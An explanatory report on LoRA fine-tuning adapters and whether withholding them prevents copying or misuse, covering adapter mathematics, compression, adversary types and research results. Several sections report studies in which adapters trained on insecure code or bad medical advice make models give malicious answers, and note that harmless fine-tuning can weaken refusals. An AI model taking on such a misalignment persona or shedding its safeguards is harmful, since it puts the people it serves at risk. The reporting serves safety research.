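# Whether withholding fine-tuning adapters protects model capabilities from misuse

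## What is a fine-tuning adapter, and what does it mean to withhold one?

A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a finished AI model to change its behavior without altering the model's original weights. An adapter can give a general language model a new skill, such as drafting contracts in a particular format, or change its tone or which requests it refuses. The adapter is a separate file, often less than one percent of the model's size, so its owner can publish the model and withhold the adapter, or build a private adapter on a model that somebody else published. Owners who do this usually hope to stop other people from copying the adapted capability or doing harm with it. Whether they succeed depends on who wants the capability and how else those people could get it.

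### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into a new one. The lists at intermediate layers are called hidden representations. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to pick a token. Most users see only the resulting text. Someone who can also see logits or hidden representations gets much more information from each query, which makes the model easier to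 imitate.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the most expensive. Developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to produce a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

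A freshly pretrained language model only predicts the next token, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on prompts paired with good responses. According to *LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial for users of the British research supercomputer Isambard-AI, hundreds to low millions of examples are typically enough because fine-tuning refines capabilities the model already has. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts instead of example responses. A person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where software can often check the result.

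### Why developers train adapters

Either kind of fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, but this takes a lot of memory. Isambard gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights. For each weight, the training software keeps a working copy (2 bytes), a gradient that gives the direction of the next adjustment (2 bytes), a more precise master copy (4 bytes) and two running averages (8 bytes). At 16 bytes per weight, the total is about 119 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), while one of the supercomputer's processors has 96 GiB. If the original weights stay frozen and only an adapter is trained, the total falls to about 16 GiB. Storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each, a method called QLoRA, reduces it to about 5 GiB. All three totals leave out the memory for intermediate results.

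Storage is the other reason. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the Microsoft paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, calculated the saving for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. A fully fine-tuned copy took up 350 GB and an adapter 35 MB. One hundred customised versions would need about 35 TB as full copies, but about 354 GB as one shared base model with a hundred adapters. A server can swap between adapters quickly, or keep many in memory and answer requests for all of them at once.

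In most practical cases, an adapter can hold everything that fine-tuning adds to a model. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of many sizes with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. Adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even the smallest possible LoRA adapter matched full fine-tuning. Adapters fell behind when the training set was too large for the number of weights they had.

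An adapter can be a concern even if it teaches a model nothing dangerous, because it can weaken the model's refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four open-weight models on harmless material such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. The models generally gave harmful answers more often after the first one or two passes through the data, then less often after later passes. They also found that the automatic judge wrongly labelled many incoherent answers as unsafe, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

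### The LoRA formula and the size of an adapter

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W to get its output. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, typically between 8 and 64. The weight update ΔW is (α/r)BA, where the constant α sets the strength of the correction. Isambard uses α = 32 with r = 16, which doubles BA. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model.

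A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78 percent of the number in the full matrix.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven such matrices in each, some of them larger or smaller than 4096 by 4096. A rank-16 adapter on all of them has 1,310,720 weights per layer and 41,943,040 in total, about 0.52 percent of the model. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter takes up 84 MB and the model about 16 GB. Larger models have larger adapters, but these are still portable. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a size of 1.9 GiB for an adapter with one percent of the weights of a 100-billion-weight model, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

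An owner can also do the addition once, store W' in place of W and discard the separate file. The resulting merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model. Hu and colleagues found that an older style of adapter, which inserts extra layers into the network, slowed a GPT-2 model by 21 to 30 percent on short single requests. Anyone who has the adapter can undo the merge by subtracting the same correction from W' to recover W.

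The word "rank" has an exact meaning, and the usual tool for finding the rank of a matrix is the singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix M into a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, v, multiplies it by a number, σ, and sends it out along another direction, u. The numbers σ are the singular values, and the pieces come in order of σ, largest first. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix in a trained model usually has 4096 nonzero singular values, while a rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16, because its output depends on the input only through the 16 numbers that A produces.

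Keeping only the first few pieces of the decomposition gives the closest approximation possible at that rank, so the singular values show how much of a weight update a thin pair of matrices could hold. The decomposition also turns any rank-16 update back into a thin pair. That pair will rarely match the owner's B and A, since many pairs have the same product. But the model's behaviour depends only on the product, so a copier who obtains ΔW doesn't need the original file.

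### Arrangements that count as withholding

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. An adapter complicates this classification because its level of access can differ from its base model's. For example, the base model may be open to everyone while the adapter is available to only a few people.

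Providers often keep the adapter on a server and let users reach it through an API (application programming interface), which their software uses to send requests and receive answers. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a commercial service of this kind. The customer uploads examples, Microsoft fine-tunes a model with LoRA, and the customer deploys the result on Microsoft's platform. Microsoft lets a wider group of users train models, but only those with an owner's role can deploy them. Some of the models on offer, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, are open-weight, so a customer can have a private adapter for a public base model.

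An owner can also let approved users download the adapter. Meta already distributes its Llama models this way through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where users have to accept the licence, request access and wait for approval before downloading them. After the download, the owner depends on the user's honesty and the licence terms. El Feghali and colleagues add that secure distribution becomes impractical as models grow and owners create more levels of access. They also object that an open-weight release loses much of its purpose if the developer has to withhold some of the weights.

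A provider could also put the adapter on the user's own device in encrypted form, with a key that only a secure enclave can use. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot normally read. Adapters on consumer devices have a recent precedent. Apple let app developers train adapters for its on-device language model and ship them with their apps if it had granted them an entitlement to do so. The entitlement controlled who could deploy an adapter but did not determine who could read the file. Each adapter worked with only one version of the system model. Apple has since dropped the scheme, and support ends with OS 27, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum.

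Some adapters never reach any user. A research team might fine-tune an open-weight model on virology papers to find out how dangerous it could become, then publish the measurements but keep the adapter private.

Publishing a merged model releases the capability even if the owner keeps the adapter file private, because anyone who downloads the weights can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall the weights after such a release, and that users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model where no one is monitoring it. Open sharing of both LoRA adapters and merged weights is nevertheless commonplace, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

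### Copying and misuse

Owners withhold adapters for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is to prevent copying, where someone obtains the adapter, or a substitute that behaves like it, against the owner's wishes. Copying harms the owner, who paid for the data and the training. The second is to prevent misuse, where someone uses the capability to harm other people, with or without a copy of the adapter.

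Suppose a marketing company fine-tunes an open-weight model to write unusually persuasive letters and sells access through an API, keeping the adapter on its own servers. It also caps the number of queries per account so that no competitor can collect enough letters to train a substitute. This may work well against copying, but a fraudster with a paid account needs only a few hundred letters, which the cap allows. Unless the company also checks who its customers are and what they ask for, these measures do nothing to protect the people who receive the letters.

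Restricting access to an adapter can also keep it from criminals without protecting its owner from competition. For example, an owner might license a hazardous laboratory adapter to a dozen vetted institutes, and one of them might use it to build a rival product.

Hosting lets the owner act against misuse by logging requests, refusing some of them and closing accounts, but it can also let more people do harm. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats release and access as separate questions for AI systems generally, and notes that a convenient user interface can put either an open-weight or a closed model within reach of malicious people with few computer skills. Someone who cannot set up the model an adapter belongs to can do little with the raw adapter file, but can still use a web page with a text box.

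### Who might want the capability, and what it costs them

Li and colleagues classify attackers on fine-tuned models by whether they have access to the training data, the weights, the channels through which people share adapters, or a commercial fine-tuning service. Most of those attackers want to corrupt a model. This report is about people who want to use a capability that its owner has withheld, but access is still the most practical way to classify them.

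| Adversary | What they start with | How they get the capability | What they spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only send queries | Answers from the hosted model, sometimes with logits | Trains a substitute on the answers | Query fees, computing, time before the owner notices |
| Holder of released weights | The base model, and perhaps a merged or related model | Works out the weight update from the published numbers | Computing and mathematical skill |
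| Independent trainer | The base model and other data | Trains an equivalent adapter | Data, computing and skill |
| Thief | A way into a server, a device or the owner's staff | Takes the file | The cost of the break-in and the risk of arrest |
| Authorised user with bad intent | Permission to use the adapter | Uses it as it stands | The price of access and the risk of exposure |

For each adversary, the question is how much withholding the adapter adds to the effort, expense and risk of obtaining the capability, compared with making the adapter public. Using a public adapter usually takes little more than a download and a computer that can run the model. When the adapter is withheld, the adversary may need money, data, computing, skill and time, and may risk getting caught. For an authorised user, the difference may be close to zero.

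An adversary who can get an adapter in several ways will choose the cheapest. An owner who spends heavily on server security gains little if outsiders can train the same adapter for a few hundred dollars. Strong security still helps against someone who lacks the data or skill to train one, so whether withholding an adapter prevents misuse can depend on the adversary.

Isambard's tutorial trains an instruction-following adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset, and allows about 15 minutes on a single processor. If somebody withheld that adapter, anyone with the tutorial could make another for roughly the price of renting a processor for 15 minutes. A company might use the same software and settings to train an adapter on ten years of confidential engineering records. That adapter would also have 41,943,040 weights and take up 84 MB, but an outsider without the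 records could not repeat the training and would have to find suitable data elsewhere, query the model, or steal the file.

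## How does a low-rank adapter change what a model does?

With a LoRA adapter in place, a matrix W turns an input vector x into

Wx + (α/r)BAx

The first term is the base model's output, and the adapter computes the second in two steps. First, A reduces x, which may have thousands of entries, to r numbers. Each number comes from multiplying one row of A by x entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is large when x points the same way as the row, so each row acts as a detector for one pattern in the input. Then B turns the r numbers into a change in the layer's output. Each column of B is a fixed direction, and the corresponding number sets how far the output moves in that direction.

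### A forward pass at rank 1

Suppose the adapter has one detector, a = (1, 0, 1), and one output direction, b = (1, 2, 0), with α/r set to 1. The input is (2, 5, 1). The detector gives 1×2 + 0×5 + 1×1 = 3, so the layer's output changes by 3 × (1, 2, 0) = (3, 6, 0). If the layer's output was (4, 1, 2) in the base model, it is (7, 7, 2) in the adapted model.

The 5 in the input makes no difference because the detector has a zero in that position. An input of (2, 5, −2) gives a reading of 0, so the adapter does nothing. Whatever the input, this adapter can only push the output along (1, 2, 0) or in the opposite direction. Its weight update is the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0).

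Each layer adds its result to a running hidden representation, so every later layer receives the shift as part of its input. Because those layers are nonlinear, a modest shift can switch on units that would have stayed off. Later tokens also draw on the representations of earlier ones, so a change made while the model reads a question can affect the whole answer. The logits change, the model picks a different token, and that token becomes part of the input for the next one.

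In principle, an adapter's detectors make it selective, because it has little effect on inputs they don't respond to. *LoRAtorio* (2025), a paper on combining adapters for image models, relies on this when it uses the size of an adapter's effect to judge whether the adapter is relevant to a request. In language models, adapters are often much less selective. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that an adapter added on a training example with those it added on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For almost every task, nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line.

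*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much of an adapter's gain remains when its output at each matrix is replaced with one constant vector, the same for every input and token. Across 18 models, an average of 85 percent remained. Removing the constant part and keeping the rest still left 61 percent, so the two parts must overlap in what they do. When the adapter was active mattered more. An adapter active only while the model read the input kept 83 percent of its gain, compared with 12 percent for one active only while the model wrote the answer.

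### What single directions can do

If an adapter shifts the hidden representation the same way for every input, any complicated effects must come mostly from how the base model processes that shift. A large model already has internal features for writing styles, tones, reasoning habits and kinds of character, and its later layers respond to them. An adapter that moves the hidden representation along one of these features can change answers on many subjects without containing any information about those subjects.

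Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) ran the clearest test with a useful skill in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter covered seven matrices in each of 64 layers, giving 448 detectors, and had less than 0.03 percent as many weights as the model. They compared it with full fine-tuning on the same examples.

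| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the adapter's shortfall there amounts to three problems. Some of the detectors responded to something obvious, such as single-letter variables or the word "Wait", which reasoning models write before reconsidering a step. But when Ward and colleagues tried to cause reasoning behaviour by pushing the model along individual directions, the results were inconclusive. They needed pushes more than 50 times the normal size to see much effect, and the model then tended to backtrack constantly. The 448 small pushes together produce most of the gain, but nobody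 has shown that any single one is responsible for it.

Single directions have had clearer effects on a model's character. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The post *emergent misalignment on a budget* found that an adapter on one layer is enough to cause it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's hidden representations as it runs, reproduced only part of the effect when derived from that adapter. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* optimised a vector without an adapter, to make a model write harmful code on a single example. That vector also made harmful answers to open-ended questions more likely.

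Drake and Eberstadt (2026) recount in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that Soligo, Turner and colleagues went further in 2025 with a rank-1 adapter. They extracted a direction from a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, used it to steer the original model, and ablated it (removed it from the hidden representations) in the misaligned model and two sibling models. All these models came from the same instruction-tuned parent, which left open whether the direction originated in that parent or predated its instruction tuning.

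### The misalignment persona in Qwen2.5

Drake and Eberstadt studied that question, and also tested whether LoRA and full fine-tuning bring out the same behaviour when the training data are the same. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests with insecure solutions. The examples did not mention the flaws. Control models were trained on secure solutions to the same requests. The researchers then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and a second language model judged 800 answers for coherence and misalignment.

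Over four training runs, the instruction-tuned model gave coherent, misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time after training with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. A fifth run showed the same pattern, but in one of the four, the adapter had no apparent effect. These rates are low enough for errors by the judge to matter. The difference also depends on the training data. When the data was openly bad medical advice, both methods produced misaligned answers more than 20 percent of the time.

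To look for a cause, they averaged the model's hidden representations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and called the difference between the two averages the direction of a misalignment persona. They added a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to an average of 2.8 percent across three training runs, against about 1.1 percent for a random direction of the same length. They excluded a fourth run because it produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction. On 20 questions not used to find the direction, the raw base model gave misaligned answers 6.3 percent of the time with the direction added and 3.4 percent with a random one. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 percent.

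In the inversion test, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then stopped subtracting it before testing. The misalignment rate rose from 19 to 28 percent at 32 billion weights and from 24 to 50 percent at 7 billion, while subtracting random directions did not raise it. They think that training compensated for the subtraction by moving the model further towards the persona, and that the excess remained when the subtraction stopped. Adding the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code produced no more misalignment than leaving it out. The effect of a direction on a finished model is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding or subtracting it during training.

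They also varied the rank. In the 32-billion-weight model, misaligned answers fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. In the 14-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models, the rate was about 2 percent or less at every rank. A possible reason is that moving towards the persona made the insecure code easier to predict in the 32-billion-weight model but not in the 7-billion-weight one, so training would not have pushed the smaller model towards the persona.

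An adapter's rank affects how far it trains, so low rank itself may not be the cause of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore repeated the training at ranks 1 and 64 with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The table orders the results by final training loss, a measure of how badly the model still predicts the training examples.

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers |
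|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

They had predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment at every learning rate, but it didn't at the lowest, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. They now attribute the results to dose, meaning rank and learning rate together. Among prose answers, misalignment rises and then falls as the adapter fits the data better, perhaps because a well-trained adapter can represent insecure coding directly, without the persona. Each row is a single training run.

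A rise and fall would also fit an earlier experiment by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of the same model and found the most misalignment at around rank 50. But rates were only about 2 percent, and most of the effect came from two questions. Dose doesn't explain why full fine-tuning produced so little misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA, and misalignment stayed near zero even at a learning rate where the losses matched.

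### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions in a matrix nearly unchanged. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions were new and lay almost at right angles to every direction in the original decomposition, and the researchers named these intruder dimensions. In Llama 2 7B they appeared at ranks up to 256, but an adapter of rank 2048 trained on mathematics had none.

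Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions hold the new skill by shrinking the strongest one in every matrix and leaving everything else unchanged. In a Llama 2 model with a rank-256 mathematics adapter, reducing these intruders to 30 percent of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent. It also undid a third of the forgetting, the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's general ability to predict text. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse. Intruder dimensions, the most conspicuous parts of these updates, therefore contributed much more to forgetting than to the skill, at least at full strength.

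In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate a threshold for each matrix from the singular values of W alone. The update should create an intruder if the largest singular value of ΔW, which is (α/r)σ₁(BA), exceeds that threshold. They tested this by scaling 18 adapters up and down. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82 percent of the matrices, but assigning every matrix its adapter's median value did equally well. More impressively, the formula was good at identifying which matrices would have intruders at the adapter's normal strength.

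It also explains the difference between the two methods. Full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 400 directions per matrix, so even the strongest was 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. LoRA has to fit a comparable change into r directions. The base model also matters. With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in 91 percent of the matrices in Mistral 7B and in none in OLMo 2 7B. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Mistral, the share of matrices with intruders fell from 91 to 27 percent, while the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 64.6 to 68.8 percent. Evidently, two adapters can teach the same skill but change the weights very differently.

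### Bringing out an ability or adding knowledge

Some adapters bring out an ability that the base model already has, and others add information that it lacks. Both kinds use the same arithmetic, but their detectors serve different functions.

Changing a single fact shows what adding knowledge requires. Let k be the vector that reaches a layer when the prompt asks about the fact, and suppose the layer should output v_new instead of v_old. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of reusing adapters, proves for a simplified model that a rank-1 update with this effect must have the form

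ΔW = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v_new − v_old. A vector at right angles to k gives zero, so other prompts can keep their old answers. The detector only has to recognise one prompt, and a second unrelated fact needs a second detector. The model also fails to combine the new fact with what it knows about other entities. For instance, an adapter might teach a model who runs a company, but the model might still be unable to work out where the company's head was born, even if it knows that person's birthplace.

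A constant vector can't store facts this way, because it is the same for every question. If it keeps 85 percent of an adapter's gain, the base model must supply most of what distinguishes one answer from another. Ward and colleagues' adapter also suggests that the base model supplies most of the knowledge, since 1,000 worked solutions are very little material for learning mathematics and science from scratch.

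The strongest evidence that the base model already has an ability comes from obtaining it without fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt built a second persona direction using only the original instruction-tuned model. They prompted it to behave either wickedly or ethically and compared its hidden representations. When they added this direction to the same model, 11.5 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a random direction. Failing to obtain an ability this way is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The persona direction from the insecure-code adapter, applied to the original model at the same strength, produced no misaligned answers in 800, so anyone who had tried only that direction might have concluded that the model had no such persona.

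Experiments on other tasks give conflicting results about how much adapters add. *Reusable Low-Rank Subspaces Explain Why Cross-Modal Transfer Adapts with Tiny Updates* reports that fine-tuning a language model to forecast time series redistributed a small set of existing directions instead of building new ones. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling trained adapters to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words and found new directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the tokens that mattered for the task.

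The same dataset can bring out an existing ability and teach a new one. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank experiment, broad misalignment fell as rank rose, while the rate of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4 to 5.4 percent. They infer that small adapters drew on a persona the model already had, while larger ones learned the narrow skill itself. This matters for withholding because if an adapter only brings out an ability, anyone who can download the base model already has most of what the owner is trying to protect.

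### Reading an adapter's function from its weights

An adapter's weights show its rank, its strength and which layers it changes. Xie and Alanwar's method can use these weights and the base model's to estimate how much the adapter will damage the model's general ability. Nobody has a dependable way to determine from the weights alone what the adapter makes the model do.

Researchers can still interpret only some individual detectors. Ward and colleagues' automated method assigned a single, clear meaning to 22 percent of their detectors, but to 62 percent of the roughly 2,000 features they found by analysing all the detectors' readings together. The method based these labels on text the model was processing, and Ward and colleagues suspect that many of them miss a feature's true role.

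Searching for a known behaviour is also hard. Drake and Eberstadt found that their insecure-code adapters wrote into the persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance would predict, against 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. This possible signature disappeared when they substituted their second persona direction, although that one also causes misalignment. For the model trained on bad medical advice, the weight update lined up with the persona direction only 1.1 to 1.2 times as strongly as with an unrelated direction for sentiment. The difference became clear only when they ran the model and measured its hidden representations. The shift along the persona direction was 9.5 times as large for bad medical advice as for good advice, and the shift along the other was 2.6 times as large.

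## How little information can a fine-tuned behaviour take up?

An adapter that mostly brings out abilities the base model already has may need very little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a language model's score on school mathematics by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total. The difficulty of recreating such a small adapter depends mainly on whether the copier can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

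### Parameters, bits and programs

Three common measures of the size of a fine-tuned behaviour can give very different results. The parameter count is the number of weights that training could adjust. The stored size is the number of bits in the smallest file that keeps the behaviour. It can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests, because many weights need little precision and some hardly matter. Program length counts everything that turns the base model into one that does the task, including the code, and the program can contain a prompt or some training examples instead of weights.

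### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines uses an estimate that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li derived it in 2024 by training networks on artificial datasets containing a known amount of information. It is the most a network can store after very long training, and applying it to adapters is an extrapolation. At that rate, the rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, with 41,943,040 weights, could hold about 84 million bits. A rank-1 adapter has a sixteenth as many weights, 2,621,440, and could hold about 5.2 million bits.

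The better a model already predicts a supervised dataset, the less information the dataset holds for it. A compressed copy of the text only has to record what the model fails to predict, typically about one bit per token. In theory, the rank-16 adapter could therefore memorise about 84 million tokens. Learning a general skill from the same text should take fewer bits, but Thinking Machines doesn't say how many.

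Reinforcement learning supplies much less. In the policy-gradient methods that Thinking Machines studied, each scored attempt changes the model's weights by

G = S × Adv

S is the direction the weights would have to move to make that attempt more likely. The software can compute S from the model and the attempt without knowing whether the answer was right. Adv, the advantage, is a single number for how much better the attempt scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Adv therefore carries all the information about what counts as success. If the score is either right or wrong, each attempt supplies about one bit of that information, even when the attempt is thousands of tokens long.

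In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset. At no more than one bit per attempt, that gives at most about 320,000 bits, roughly a sixteenth of the estimated capacity of a rank-1 adapter. This would explain why rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in those experiments. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

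One bit per attempt is an upper limit for this family of methods, though other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, all the scores are the same and it learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning with so little information therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

### When adapters fall behind

How well an adapter works depends on which matrices it modifies as well as on its size. The layers of a language model contain attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapting only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices,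 although both had about 250 million weights. Adapting both kinds was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone. A possible reason is that the matrices with the most weights have the most influence on how the model changes early in fine-tuning, so an adapter that leaves them out can't imitate full fine-tuning.

When a dataset is too large for an adapter, learning slows but doesn't stop. In supervised training, adapters of every rank matched full fine-tuning at first, and the lowest ranks fell behind earliest. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and rank 4 began to lag at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while rank 8 and above kept up. Averaging each training step over a large batch of examples also hurts adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank doesn't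 fix that.

### Compressing a finished adapter

An adapter's capacity is only an upper limit on the information it contains. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured how many bits finished adapters need. They trained rank-16 adapters with ordinary supervised training and compressed them by storing each weight with less precision. To get below one bit per weight, they also removed whole directions. After each compression, they reloaded the file and checked how much of the adapter's improvement on unseen text remained. They define the behavioural rate as the size of the smallest file that keeps 90 percent of that improvement.

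For a mathematics dataset on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0.41 bits per weight. An adapter of that shape has about 40 million weights, so 2 MB was enough to get most of the improvement that the full 81 MB file gave. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model with extra mathematical training, the same dataset needed 1.03 bits per weight, or about 5 MB. The two models improved by different amounts, so the second didn't necessarily have more to learn. But the comparison does show that the number of bits needed to learn a dataset depends on the model. The rate also rose when the training data contained more distinct examples, even with the same amount of computing.

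A file that reproduces the weights more accurately can preserve the behaviour less well. David and colleagues compared two ways of compressing a mathematics adapter to about one bit per weight. The more accurate method had a relative error of 0.54 and kept 3 percent of the adapter's improvement, while the other had an error of 0.56 and kept 86 percent. The more accurate method had saved space by deleting small but important rows of the matrices.

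Compression can even improve an adapter. David and colleagues trained some adapters on mathematics problems with correct answers but explanations taken from other problems. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. Compressing the damaged adapter raised the score to 82.9 percent, higher than before fine-tuning. Much of the harm lay in the update's strongest directions, which rough compression weakened. Nobody knows whether ordinary training errors behave the same way, but a copier can equal or exceed the owner's results without closely matching the owner's weights.

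### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, a LoRA adapter needs a full-length detector and a full-length output direction for every matrix it changes, which comes to millions of weights in an eight-billion-weight model. Morris and colleagues got below this with TinyLoRA, a method that takes the directions from the base model. It works like this:

1. Take the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W and keep the two strongest pieces. Their output directions form a matrix U, their singular values a matrix Σ, and their input directions a matrix V. All three stay fixed.
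2. Generate one or more random 2 by 2 matrices, P₁ to Pᵤ, and keep them fixed as well.
3. Train only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each random matrix to use:

 W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

4. To save more space, make several weight matrices share the same trained numbers.

Vᵀ reduces the input to two numbers, the mixture of random matrices recombines them, and UΣ maps the result onto directions that W already uses strongly. For example, if there is one random matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0, 3), and training sets v₁ to 0.5, the two numbers are multiplied by a matrix with rows (0.5, −1) and (0, 1.5). TinyLoRA can change how a weight matrix's existing directions connect, but it can't add new ones.

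Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, or 196 matrices. One number per matrix would make 196 parameters, but sharing each number among up to 16 matrices reduces that to 13. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. That doesn't include the base model, the random matrices or the sharing rule, and the numbers are useless without them.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Before this training, the model scored 76 percent. It scored 91 percent with 13 trained parameters and 95 percent with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. According to Morris and colleagues, supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

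The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, however. In a second experiment they trained the same model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions, including these four:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
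| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
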